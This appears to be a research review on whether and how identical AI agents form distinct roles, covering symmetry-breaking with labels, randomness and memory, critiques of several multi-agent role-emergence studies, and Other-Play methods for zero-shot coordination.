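*Theory of Scene* describes a "symmetry trap" in which copies collide when they should split up, and measures that separate them also keep them apart when they should meet. In its main test, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight targets. In some tasks, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in others only if both chose it at the same step. The agents could not communicate, but one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower".

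With an ordinary prompt to reason and then act, the copies completed 97% of the tasks that required them to meet but only 41% of those that required them to split up. Two agents that each picked a remaining target at random would complete a calculated 98% of the splitting tasks in time, because they need only four successful steps out of ten. The copies did worse because they kept choosing the same target.

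The order of the list explains much of the failure. When the researchers reversed the list that one agent saw, success rose to 95% in the splitting tasks and fell to zero in the meeting tasks.

Asking each agent to predict the other's choice raised success in the splitting tasks to 73%, but lowered it in the meeting tasks to 87%. The predictions were correct about 92% of the time when the agents had to meet, but only about 30% when they had to split up. An agent that expects its partner to take the red ball may choose the blue one, but the partner, being a copy, may reason the same way and also choose blue.

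The researchers' remedy was to instruct each agent to reason about the task and not about its partner. The agent first works out whether a target needs one agent or both. It then puts the targets in an order that its partner can also work out, and takes the share that matches its label. For example, the Leader might take the first remaining target and the Follower the second. Their success rate averaged 99.6% across splitting, meeting and mixed tasks, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted each other's choices.

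The researchers then kept these instructions and changed only the labels. The table shows the results in the splitting tasks.

| Labels | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% |

Without labels, even good instructions could not separate the copies reliably. With labels but no instructions for using them, the copies had also collided often. Random choice would have done almost as well as the remedy in the splitting tasks but would have failed in the meeting tasks, so the remedy's main benefit is that the same agents can do both. The researchers supplied the method for dividing the work, so the copies did not differ unprompted. The experiments used only open models with at most 35 billion weights.

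### Knowing that the partner is a copy

A model that knows its partner is a copy could infer that its own first choice is likely to clash with its partner's. Ballestero and colleagues tested this by telling models that they were facing an identical copy. When the task was to choose different actions, matching fell by only two percentage points on average, which could easily be due to chance. Models that did not write out their reasoning improved substantially, though they had done worse to begin with.

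Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse in an experiment from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). One player sees a cat or a dog, and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a lamp for free, or pay to let its partner see the animal. The players have not agreed what the lamp means, so paying is the safer choice. GPT-5.2 paid about 75% of the time when it was not told that its partner was a copy. When it was told, it paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could not use the lamp to identify the animal.

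This game is only indirect evidence about how copies divide work, because its two players already have different jobs and must share a convention. But it shows that a model may rely on a copy to understand a signal that the model itself uses inconsistently. Newer models did not reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pay more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2.

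### Group conversations

Conversation might give copies more chances to diverge, since one member's message can prompt another to do something different. El Kandoussi gave groups a project to plan, usually a food delivery app, and told each member only its own name and the others' names. The five traits in each member's profile were sending short replies with no content, commenting on the discussion, assigning tasks, naming technologies and agreeing with a named colleague.

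Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B had much more similar behaviour profiles (cosine similarity 0.85) than groups of different models did (0.56), but this gap depended heavily on the prompt. When the researcher left the prompt empty, the similarity in mixed groups rose to 0.89, about the same as among copies. Removing only the list of other members did not change the similarity. Replacing neutral names such as "Agent-A" with the models' real names raised it to 0.77.

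El Kandoussi argues that the differences arose from interaction, because models working alone showed almost none of the five traits. But a model working alone has no one to agree with or give tasks to, so the comparison cannot rule out that each model brought its own conversational habits to the group. The study also did not measure how good the plans were, so it is unclear whether the differences helped.

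The mixed groups included a crashed member, DeepSeek R1. Its provider had withdrawn the model, so an error message appeared in the chat whenever its turn came. Other members responded to its absence 13 times, in six of the 21 standard runs. They only noted the absence in eight of these messages, took over its work in two, and gave its tasks to other members in three. The groups of copies had no crashed member, so the experiment does not show whether copies would cover for one another, and the two kinds of group differed in more than the choice of models.

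### Newer models and dice

Unlike small models, some of the strongest recent models can recognise when copies are stuck and use a source of randomness to separate them, but they still need that source. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models in November 2026. When prompted to choose between two answers with given probabilities, all four always gave the more likely answer. One model wrote in its reply that it had no random number generator. When a tool supplied a random number, the models' choices followed the given probabilities.

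In a harder test, 81 agents on a grid each held one of three roles. An agent had one conflict for every neighbour with the same role, and the goal was to have no conflicts. The agents had no memory, and each saw only its own role and those of its six neighbours. Such a group can get stuck when switching roles would raise an agent's conflicts from one to two or three. The agent keeps its role, even though the group may need some agents to accept extra conflicts for a while to reach the goal.

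Wang offered the models a die, a tool that draws a role at random using weights the model sets, and did not tell them when to use it. In single tests of the stuck position, Claude Opus 5.5 used the die to switch roles in 21 of 96 cases. The other three models together did so in only 4 of nearly 4,700 cases, and no model switched without the die. Claude Opus 5.5's average weights were 74% for staying and 26% for the role that would add one conflict. Its stated reason, when asked, was that the neighbour with the same role faced the same situation, so the conflict would continue if both stayed.

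On the full grid, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 removed every conflict in both runs, after 22 and 34 rounds. Agents running the other models still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. Once the conflicts were gone, the Claude agents stopped using the die and kept their roles. They could do this without memory because each new prompt included the agent's current role.

The agents began with random roles and neighbours never chose at the same time, so the experiment did not start from perfect symmetry. It is good evidence that a model can use randomness where it helps and stop when it is no longer needed, but weaker evidence that copies can create roles from a symmetric start.

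The difference between models also appeared in a traffic game, where twelve agents travelled in opposite directions along three lanes. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 formed one-way lanes without a die. When a blocked agent faced the same situation again, it changed its answer about half the time. Agents running GPT-6.2 Astra changed their answer only about one time in twenty. They never formed one-way lanes without the die, but did in one of two runs with it.

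## Do roles form when language-model agents interact over time?

Copies of one language model can come to behave differently during a long interaction, but there is little good evidence that they settle into lasting roles. Each copy can build up its own history, which becomes part of the text it reads next. Several recent studies report roles among language-model agents, but most either gave the agents different models, personalities or preferences at the start, or did not check whether chance could explain the differences.

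### How memory separates copies

A frozen model's weights no longer change, but its behaviour still depends on the text it receives, which may include notes about the past. Two copies with the same policy π and the same observation *o* can act differently if they have different notes, *m*₁ and *m*₂, because one acts according to π(*o*, *m*₁) and the other according to π(*o*, *m*₂). The notes work like an agent label, except that each agent writes its own.

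Agents that record only their past actions are as likely to keep clashing (choosing the same job) as to keep dividing the work. In the XOR game, suppose both copies toss a coin to choose a job in the first round, note which job they did, and each repeat it 90% of the time in the second round. If they chose different jobs at first, they do so again 82% of the time, because either both repeat (81%) or both switch (1%). If they clashed at first, they clash again 82% of the time for the same reason.

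The copies do better if they also note whether they earned a point, and follow the rule "repeat your job if it worked, otherwise toss a coin". If they choose the same job, they both toss again in the next round, and once they choose different jobs, they keep them. The chance that they have still not chosen different jobs after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Their weights never change, so deleting the notes would make them interchangeable again.

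A log that all the copies read cannot by itself make them act differently, any more than a coin toss they all see can. The log helps only if it names the agents and each copy knows its own name.

Memory is only one possible source of differences between agents, so when judging a report of roles, it helps to ask whether all the agents ran on one model and received the same prompt, whether their differences were larger than chance would produce, and whether a rule in the researchers' program produced those differences.

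The table compares five studies on these questions. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) simulated visitors to a bar. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) had agents compete for a limited resource. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rural society. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) gave three agents a shared store of text that gradually decayed. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks.

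| Study | One model? | One prompt? | Roles beyond chance? | Rules that could create differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takata and colleagues | Yes | Yes, apart from names | Not tested | Random starting positions |
| Mori and Johnson | No, six models | No, six personalities | Not tested within groups | Some random switching of actions |
| Ji and colleagues | Yes, in each simulation | No, different families and preferences | Not shown by the main score | Practice raises skill |
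| Jones and Hauert | No, two or three models per team | Yes | Not tested for individual agents | None that assigns roles |
| Masumori and colleagues | No, four model families | Agents rewrote their own identity files | Topics diverged, roles not tested | Private memories |

### Twenty copies and a bar

Takata and colleagues came closest to testing identical agents. They placed 20 agents running GPT-4o on a 50-by-50 grid with a bar in the middle. At every step, each agent chose a move, wrote a message that nearby agents could read, and wrote a memory of up to 280 characters. Each agent received its memory at the next step, so it lost anything it did not copy forward.

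The prompt described the bar but gave the agents no goal. Agents inside learned only whether it was comfortable, which depended on whether fewer than 12 agents were there. The agents all began with blank memories but had different names and random starting positions. They therefore met different neighbours and soon had different memories.

Over 1,000 steps, most of the agents moved into the bar, while some stayed outside to the end. In one run, Agent 18 left when the bar was crowded and wrote that it was making room for others. Takata and colleagues describe this as an altruistic role that emerged from the agents' interactions.

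One unusual agent is weak evidence of a role, because some agent in any group will be the most extreme. Suppose the bar becomes crowded ten times, and each of 20 agents has a 30% chance of leaving each time. The average agent leaves three times, but there is a 62% chance that at least one leaves six times or more. To show that Agent 18 had a role, the researchers would need to find that it left more often than chance would plausibly explain, or that its behaviour early in the run predicted its behaviour later.

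The differences between the agents' messages appear to be temporary. Agents invited others along while walking to the bar, wrote about waiting while outside, and expressed excitement once inside. The same agent wrote all three kinds of message at different times, which the researchers interpret as adapting to the situation rather than holding a fixed role.

Across ten runs, agents that had been inside the bar longer when it first became crowded were less likely to leave within the next 50 steps. This is a better hint that history mattered, and it resembles the way simple learners sort into regulars and abstainers in the original El Farol problem. But the agents' positions could also explain the pattern. Agents inside an uncrowded bar tended to move towards the centre, so those that had been there longest were probably furthest from the edge.

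Agents outside the bar chose to stay in place 81% of the time when it was crowded and 39% of the time when it was not. Takata and colleagues see this as a strategy of waiting for space. However, agents outside received no report on crowding and could not exchange messages with agents inside, so they could learn about it only from earlier visits or from agents that had left. The bar also filled up gradually, so the agents still outside when it became crowded may have been the ones that had settled there.

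When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library" but kept the rules the same, the agents entered individually instead of gathering in groups first. The model's associations with a place therefore also affected how the agents grouped together.

Cognizant's *TerraLingua multi agent ecology* reports division of labour in a harsher setting, where agents had limited lifespans and resources and left objects that outlasted them. An AI analyst examined the agents' behaviour and group structure. Its descriptions need the same check as Agent 18's altruism, because an analyst can find a plausible role for almost any agent after the fact.

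### Personalities supplied in advance

Mori and Johnson studied groups of three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource such as energy. Only one or two units were available in each round, and the system overloaded if more agents made requests. The agents could not communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds. Across 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort 154 agents into three types by their behaviour.

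| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which the agent made a request | Rounds in which it made a request and the system overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% |

These agents were not identical, since they ran on six models from three companies and their prompts assigned each agent one of six personalities, including a neutral one with no extra guidance. Cautious agents were Conservative 58% of the time, while optimists and agents that expected trends to continue were Opportunistic about three-quarters of the time. Much of the pattern could therefore have come directly from the prompts.

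The clusters also do not show that members of the same group took different roles. The algorithm pooled agents from all 43 runs, so it could find several types even if everyone within each group behaved alike. In one set of runs with large models and four agents per group, 19 of the 20 agents were classed as Aggressive. The researchers set the number of clusters to three, so the algorithm would have returned three whatever the data looked like. They acknowledge that their statistical tests exaggerate how distinct the types are, because the tests use the same measurements that defined the clusters.

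A fairer test would give every agent in a group the same model and the neutral prompt, then check whether some consistently made more requests than others. Repeating the runs would show how much variation arises by chance.

### More overload than with random choice

The groups did worse than chance. With four agents and two units, the system overloaded when at least three agents made a request, which happened in 54% of rounds with small models and 73% with large ones. If each agent had tossed a coin, it would have happened in 31% of rounds. Model size may not explain the difference between small and large models, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness.

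The coin toss is a sensible benchmark for someone running a power grid, but the rewards encouraged agents to request more often than a coin toss would. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was room, or if it stayed out and the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point, even if staying out had left a unit for another agent. In the calculated equilibrium where all four agents follow the same strategy, each makes a request 65% of the time and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The small models did about as well as this, and the large ones did worse.

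Fixed roles might not have helped. If three agents always make a request and the fourth never does, no agent gains by changing its own strategy, but the system overloads every round.

Mori and Johnson suggest that agents which reason alike make their requests at the same time. They show that if each pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

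where *N* is the number of agents and *p* is each agent's chance of making a request. For four agents, a correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the variance, so demand exceeds capacity more often when average demand matches capacity.

Their own measurements give this explanation little support. They used a diversity score that, for three agents, ranges from 1 (perfectly correlated actions) to 3 (uncorrelated actions). Groups of three agents with the same personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while agents tossing coins scored 2.80. Groups of optimists overloaded the system in 89% of rounds simply because each agent made requests nearly all the time.

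Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. With two units available, an overload occurs only when at least three of the four agents make requests. If the large-model groups overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, their members must on average have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The Aggressive type's average of 21% is too low to include 19 such agents. Either the figures come from different sets of runs, or at least one is wrong.

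### Different models and private histories

Jones and Hauert gave three agents almost no instructions, only the same short prompt encouraging them to explore and play. The agents had no memory between cycles. They could send messages and read or write in a shared store, but the stored text became corrupted with age and disappeared after about 16 cycles, so they had to rewrite it to preserve it.

*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* reports that, over 100 cycles, teams of agents invented stories, names and filing systems that outlasted the original text. It also reports that the agents reliably allocated roles, but its measurements describe whole teams rather than individual agents. Some teams kept adding to a few long files, some wrote new files for each cycle, and others created hundreds of descriptive file names that served as a kind of map.

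All three strategies appeared among the five teams of two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent, and again among the five teams with one agent each from Claude, Kimi and Gemini. Teams with the same models and prompt can therefore develop different habits, which suggests that early choices stored outside the models shaped later behaviour. But because each team's members shared the store, it could just as easily have made them more alike as more different.

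Individual agents behaved differently, at least partly because they ran on different models. Gemini read its messages only about a quarter of the time, while Claude and Kimi usually read theirs. No team consisted of three copies of one model. Five teams included two Kimi agents, which could be used to test whether copies diverge, but Jones and Hauert do not compare them.

Each of OpenLife's six agents had its own memory and could rewrite the files that described who it was and how it should act. It read these files whenever it woke up, so a passing interest could become part of its instructions. The agents sami and uro ran on Claude, liv and ne on Gemini, me on GPT, and nyx on a local Gemma model.

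Masumori and colleagues tested whether the agents became more distinct by converting their writing into lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar content. They then measured how much closer each agent's texts were to one another than to other agents' texts. For texts that the agents wrote without being prompted by a message, this score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May and was still well above its starting level in June. For group chat, the score stayed near zero.

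The contrast fits the idea that private histories separate agents while a shared conversation makes them more alike. Differences between models cannot easily explain the rise alone, because the agents were less distinct at the start. But agents joined at different times, people helped them, and the researchers kept changing the system. One change removed instructions that told the agents to act as assistants and not to pursue goals of their own. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of this change from differences that emerged through experience.

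The most relevant comparison is between the two Claude agents. Sami wrote essays and a small game, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. This suggests that agents on the same model can develop different pursuits, but the researchers do not report how distinct the two were or how they would compare with other pairs started from scratch. Swapping the two agents' memories and identity files would be a more direct test. If sami then began composing and uro began writing essays, the difference would lie in their histories.

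Agents can have different interests without having different roles in a group. In chat, sami received the most messages, liv addressed other agents most often, and nyx remained peripheral. Sami was the first agent, and nyx was the only one using a local model, so seniority and choice of model could explain much of this pattern.

### When practice is part of the program

Ji and colleagues report stable division of labour among 18 agents that began with equal skills. Twelve of the agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family ties. In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities, discussed their plans and divided their time among three goods. The program then pooled each community's goods and distributed them according to its members' preferences.

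The researchers measured specialisation with a "lock-in" score, which reached 0.972 with equal skills and 0.985 when the groups started with different skills. One definition in the paper is the cosine similarity between how an agent divides its labour and how skilled it is at producing each good. The program raises each skill by the amount of time spent on it:

new skill = old skill + share of labour

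An agent's skills are therefore its starting skills plus a running total of its past work. The score mainly measures whether an agent keeps working in the same way, not whether it differs from other agents.

An agent that always divides its time equally has a score of exactly 1, although it has not specialised. An agent that produces only the first good starts with skills of 2, 2 and 2. After one round its skills are 3, 2 and 2, giving a score of 0.73. After ten rounds they are 12, 2 and 2, giving a score of 0.97. The score rises and levels off even though the agent's behaviour never changes. If all 18 agents produced only that good, they would have the same high score with no division of labour.

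Elsewhere, the paper defines the score as the similarity between an agent's skills and its preferences for consuming the three goods. The program drew these preferences at random, so the agents began with different objectives as well as different family ties. Under this definition, a high score means agents have spent their time producing what they like to consume. If an agent is equally skilled at producing all three goods, the calculated average similarity to random preferences is 0.83. The simulations with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.833, as we would expect if those agents had not specialised at all.

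A simpler version of the agents, without the parts that represented emotions, moral judgement and social identity, scored 0.979. Ji and colleagues conclude that stable specialisation largely comes from the language models themselves. The score cannot support this conclusion, since agents can reach 0.979 without specialising. The evidence from a second model is also doubtful, because the paper lists the same values for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on several measures, some to three decimal places. Separate simulations would be very unlikely to match so closely.

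The program gave agents a reason to specialise. Output was proportional to labour multiplied by log(1 + skill). After 30 rounds, a full-time specialist would have a skill of 32 in one good, while an agent that divided its time equally would have a skill of 12 in each. The specialist would produce 36% more per unit of labour. The same feedback from practice can create roles in other systems, but here the researchers wrote it into the rules. Running the simulation with fixed skills would show whether the agents still divided the work without this feedback.

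A similar problem affects the study's findings about leaders. Agents that made more proposals about other agents' work had more "decision authority", a measure of how closely others followed those proposals. But the formula gives zero authority to any agent that makes no such proposals, so some of this relationship follows from the definition.

### Who assigns the jobs in working systems?

In several systems that use agents for practical work, a designer or a controlling agent assigns the jobs. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, a company blog post, describes dividing a code repository among many workers, each reading only its own part. A controlling agent, called the orchestrator, assigns the tasks and receives short summaries in return. The blog post compares the orchestrator to a chief executive and identifies deciding who should do what as the hard part.

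*SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well language models perform as orchestrators. The main agent breaks a task into parts, creates a role for each part and chooses a model to fill it. It cannot do the work itself, so the other agents carry out their assignments separately. The result depends on how well one agent can design a team, so it does not show whether equal agents would have divided the work the same way.

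*Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes teams of coding agents that coordinate without an orchestrator assigning each task. Quality and performance agents post problems they find on a shared board, other agents write fixes, and review and merge agents decide which changes to accept. Agents respond to one another's work through the board, but their roles come from the prompt that sets up the team. The paper cites evidence that agents sharing lasting records can develop specialised roles, but also that teams without central checks can spread errors. Its design therefore requires a check before any change enters the code.

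Training may make fixed assignments less necessary. *s³* (2026) reports a method for training teams of copies of one model without prescribed roles or a fixed communication structure. The teams outperformed the best result from the same number of agents working alone, with the same amount of training and the same limit on text per agent. Copies can therefore learn to organise useful work together, but the higher score could come from sharing information, taking turns or forming lasting roles.

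## Can one predict which roles form and who takes them?

The task and the training method often determine whether roles form among identical agents, and sometimes how many agents each role needs. Which agent takes which role depends on chance, unless something already distinguishes the agents.

### Whether roles form, and how many agents fill them

Even when the heterogeneity gain is positive, training does not always produce roles, so to predict them one must consider the training method as well as the task. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) compared several training methods on a two-agent version of Cleanup, where the best plan is for one agent to clean and the other to pick apples. With the paper's own method, the picker kept passing part of its reward to the cleaner, and the division of labour lasted. With two other methods, the agents hardly shared any reward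 and hardly cleaned, so no apples grew.

The task fixes the number of agents in each role only if one split is better than all the others. In the toy version of Cleanup, seven agents do best with exactly three cleaners. With fourteen agents on the same map, any number of cleaners from three to ten yields the maximum of 30 apples a minute, because three cleaners are enough to keep the river completely clean and four eaters are enough to pick everything that grows.

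Trained teams do not always divide into roles in the same proportions either. When all six agents in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* shared one reward, they usually ended up as four cleaners and two pickers, but two trials ended with three of each. When each agent kept its own reward, five agents relied on a single cleaner in the paper's example run.

The number of agents in each role can also change while the agents are running. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, put five copies of one language model into a version of Cleanup with hidden rules. Each copy kept private notes over five trials on the same map. As the copies discovered the rules, they often earned more, but fewer of them did most of the cleaning. A single trial might not have shown this change.

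### Why chance decides who does what

Mao and Perrault's Cleanup team had three eaters, three cleaners and a near-idle helper. There are 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040) ways to put seven agents in order. If the first three in the order eat, the next three clean and the last one helps, reordering the eaters or the cleaners among themselves changes nothing, so the number of different arrangements is

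7! / (3! × 3! × 1!) = 5,040 / 36 = 140

If the agents are interchangeable, all 140 arrangements earn the same reward. They are also equally likely, because renaming the agents turns any arrangement into any other without changing anything that affects training. Before the program draws the agents' random starting weights, the best forecast for any agent is a three-in-seven chance of eating, a three-in-seven chance of cleaning and a one-in-seven chance of being the helper. Similarly, theory predicts that some people will become regulars at the El Farol bar, but not which ones.

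Predictions can improve once training has begun. In the example where agents drew tokens from a bag, the pattern that succeeded first became four times as likely as its reverse to produce the next success. A designer can also make the outcome more predictable by giving the agents labels or fixed starting positions, but then they are no longer fully interchangeable.

A trivial event can lead identical agents to specialise differently. In a game that Guo and colleagues built, the players are copies of the same model. Each cleans with a pair of tools, but only seven of the 16 possible pairs do anything, and a copy learns what a pair does only by using it. Copies that happen to try different pairs can therefore end up able to clean different kinds of dirt.

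### When agents from different runs meet

Suppose two training runs produce equally good teams, each with three eaters, three cleaners and a helper. If agent 7 from one run replaces agent 7 from the other, the chance that both have the same role is (3/7)² + (3/7)² + (1/7)², or 39%. If the first four agents come from one run and the last three from the other, the mixed team has the right number of agents in every role only 21% of the time. Most mixtures of the two teams are therefore worse than either original.

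A designer who can watch the agents first can pick a team with the right mix of roles. The problem is harder in zero-shot coordination, where agents have to work together immediately, without having trained together or agreed on a plan.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers. Which one varies between runs, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can tell apart from the others. The game rewards matching rather than dividing work, but the agents fail for the same reason as the mixed Cleanup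 teams, which is that the agents in each run settled arbitrarily on one of several equally good arrangements.

Their training method, Other-Play, discourages such choices. It looks for the policy that maximises

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

where *J* is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable in the game. An agent that always picks the third lever finds that its partner's "third lever" is usually a different one, so the habit does not pay. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so relabelling never changes it and both agents learn to choose it.

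Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players cannot see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints from each other about colour and rank. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play relabelled them. They trained 12 pairs with each method, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The table shows the average scores.

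| Training method | Partners from the same run | Partners from different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Extra prediction task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard. Agents trained without this task or Other-Play developed private codes. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second. Scores with familiar partners did not reveal this problem, as they were all close to 24. Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained without it.

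Other-Play cannot produce a division of labour when nothing in the game suggests one. In the XOR game, the two jobs are interchangeable. If the method relabels them at random for one agent, the pair clashes half the time whatever policies they follow, so they earn half a point on average, the same as if they chose by tossing coins. The method stops agents from relying on an arbitrary split, which would have earned them a full point.

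### When Other-Play learns incompatible policies

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that Other-Play can fail even at the problem it was designed to solve. In their formal version of that problem, every designer receives the same game, but with the players, actions and observations renamed at random. Each designer trains a whole team and contributes one agent from it. The goal is to find a learning method that works well when all the designers use it.

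Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain a point if they choose the same lever and lose one if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. They can't tell the levers apart beforehand, so they have to choose at random at first. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both policies average half a point in total, so Other-Play does not favour either. If players from separate training runs are paired, and one learned to repeat while the other learned to switch, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and their average total falls to minus half a point. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap of more than 8 points that remained in Hanabi under plain Other-Play may have the same cause.

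They proposed a remedy in which each designer trains several policies, scores them all with the same fixed formula and keeps the highest-scoring one. They proved that this is optimal in their formal problem, and it worked in two small games. But they were not satisfied, because the formula is itself an arbitrary convention that the designers have to agree on in advance.

In one of the small games, two players again try to match levers, but one of them also has an extra task in the final round. Under Other-Play, the best policies use this difference to decide who adapts. If the players fail to match at first, one particular player switches levers and the other stays put. It would work equally well for the player with the extra task to switch or for the other player to do so. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again. A difference between agents is therefore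 enough to assign roles within one team, but designers who work separately may use it differently.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a standard training method can produce Hanabi players that work well with players from other training runs if it rewards them more for keeping their choices random. After training, each agent takes its most probable action. With a weight of 0.01 on randomness, two-player teams scored 24.51 when the players came from the same run and 15.45 when they came from different runs. For four-player teams, the scores were 24.59 and 0.31. With a weight of 0.05, teams of players from different runs scored 24.45 in pairs and 24.10 in fours.

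They also prove, for a simplified form of training, that a large enough weight leads every run to the same policy, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. In the XOR game, the calculated threshold is 0.5, above which both agents end up choosing between the two options at random with equal probability. The agents become compatible because they no longer form roles, so the approach doesn't help a team that needs roles. It also failed in Yokai, another cooperative game, where separate runs produced compatible agents only when the weight was too high for the agents to learn to play well.

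Most experiments with different seeds use the same code throughout, although separate designers would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the code and kept the 11 versions whose agents played well with the partners they trained with. Agents from different runs averaged 4.89 points when they shared code and 4.85 when they did not. For this game and this method, changing the seed was about as demanding a test as changing the code.

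Another approach is to let agents agree as they play. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents that have not trained together settle on the same card by using their partner's focus of attention as a signal.

Language models have similar trouble. Hayler and colleagues asked models to write a program for both players of a game, then paired the first player from one program with the second player from another. These pairs did clearly worse than programs playing with themselves, even when the same model had written both programs. In the game with the lamp, some programs used "on" for the cat because they put it first in the pair, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so used "off". The researchers then told models to avoid arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that the players could just as well reverse. This reduced failures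 in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2 when the models chose their own moves instead of writing programs. But it also made them choose the safe option in games where they could have worked out a convention together.

### Can tests of one agent predict the group?

A role depends on what the other agents do, so an agent tested alone may not show the role it would take in a team. In the toy version of Cleanup, an agent on its own does best by spending four-ninths of its time cleaning and the rest eating, which brings in 4.4 apples a minute, so it would look like a generalist. In a team of three, the best split is one cleaner and two eaters, and in a team of seven it is three cleaners and four eaters. Testing a trained cleaner alone would also be misleading, because it would collect nothing even though its team depends on it.

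Researchers have made more progress in predicting what a group of language-model agents does as a whole. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied groups whose members met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same one of two words. An agent's first choice, before it had any memories, was a poor predictor of the word its group would settle on. Four models had almost the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running two of the models settled on "her" and groups running the other two settled on "his".

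Larger groups of the same model were also more likely to settle on one particular word, until the outcome was certain. The group size at which it became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Smaller groups could settle on either word. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups that chose between Q and M settled on M in all 40 runs, while groups that chose between F and J settled on F in only 24.

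A more thorough test of a single agent did predict how the group would behave. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, and simulations based on these probabilities closely matched groups of real language models. This method works only when there are few possible memories. An agent that remembers both players' choices between two words has 1,024 possible memories after five rounds and more than a trillion after 20. Testers could not test every possible history of an agent that writes its own notes.

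The test also has to reproduce the agent's surroundings. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when two of its ten contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Forecasts that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared the post were inaccurate, especially in networks where some agents had far more contacts than others. Forecasts that also used the number of contacts predicted how far posts spread and how many initial sharers were needed to set off a large cascade.

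These agents had no memory, and the researchers acknowledge that such forecasts should work for agents that respond only to what they are shown. The result still suggests that a tester can partly predict who does what when agents occupy different places in a network, because well-connected agents joined in at a lower fraction. It doesn't help predict which roles agents in equivalent places will take.

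Predicting individual agents more accurately may not improve forecasts of the group, because small errors can spread from one agent to the next. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) found that knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 public datasets. Whether it also improved forecasts of the group depended on how the researcher transferred the predictor to new conditions.

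Agents may also change their behaviour as the group grows. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested teams of two to ten agents that could query facts before acting, and counted a team as successful only if every member was right. With one model, each agent in a team of ten was right 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would be right 66% of the time, close to the 69% the paper reports. With Claude Opus 4.8, each agent's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 14.7% as the team grew, so testing a pair would not have predicted how a team of ten performed.

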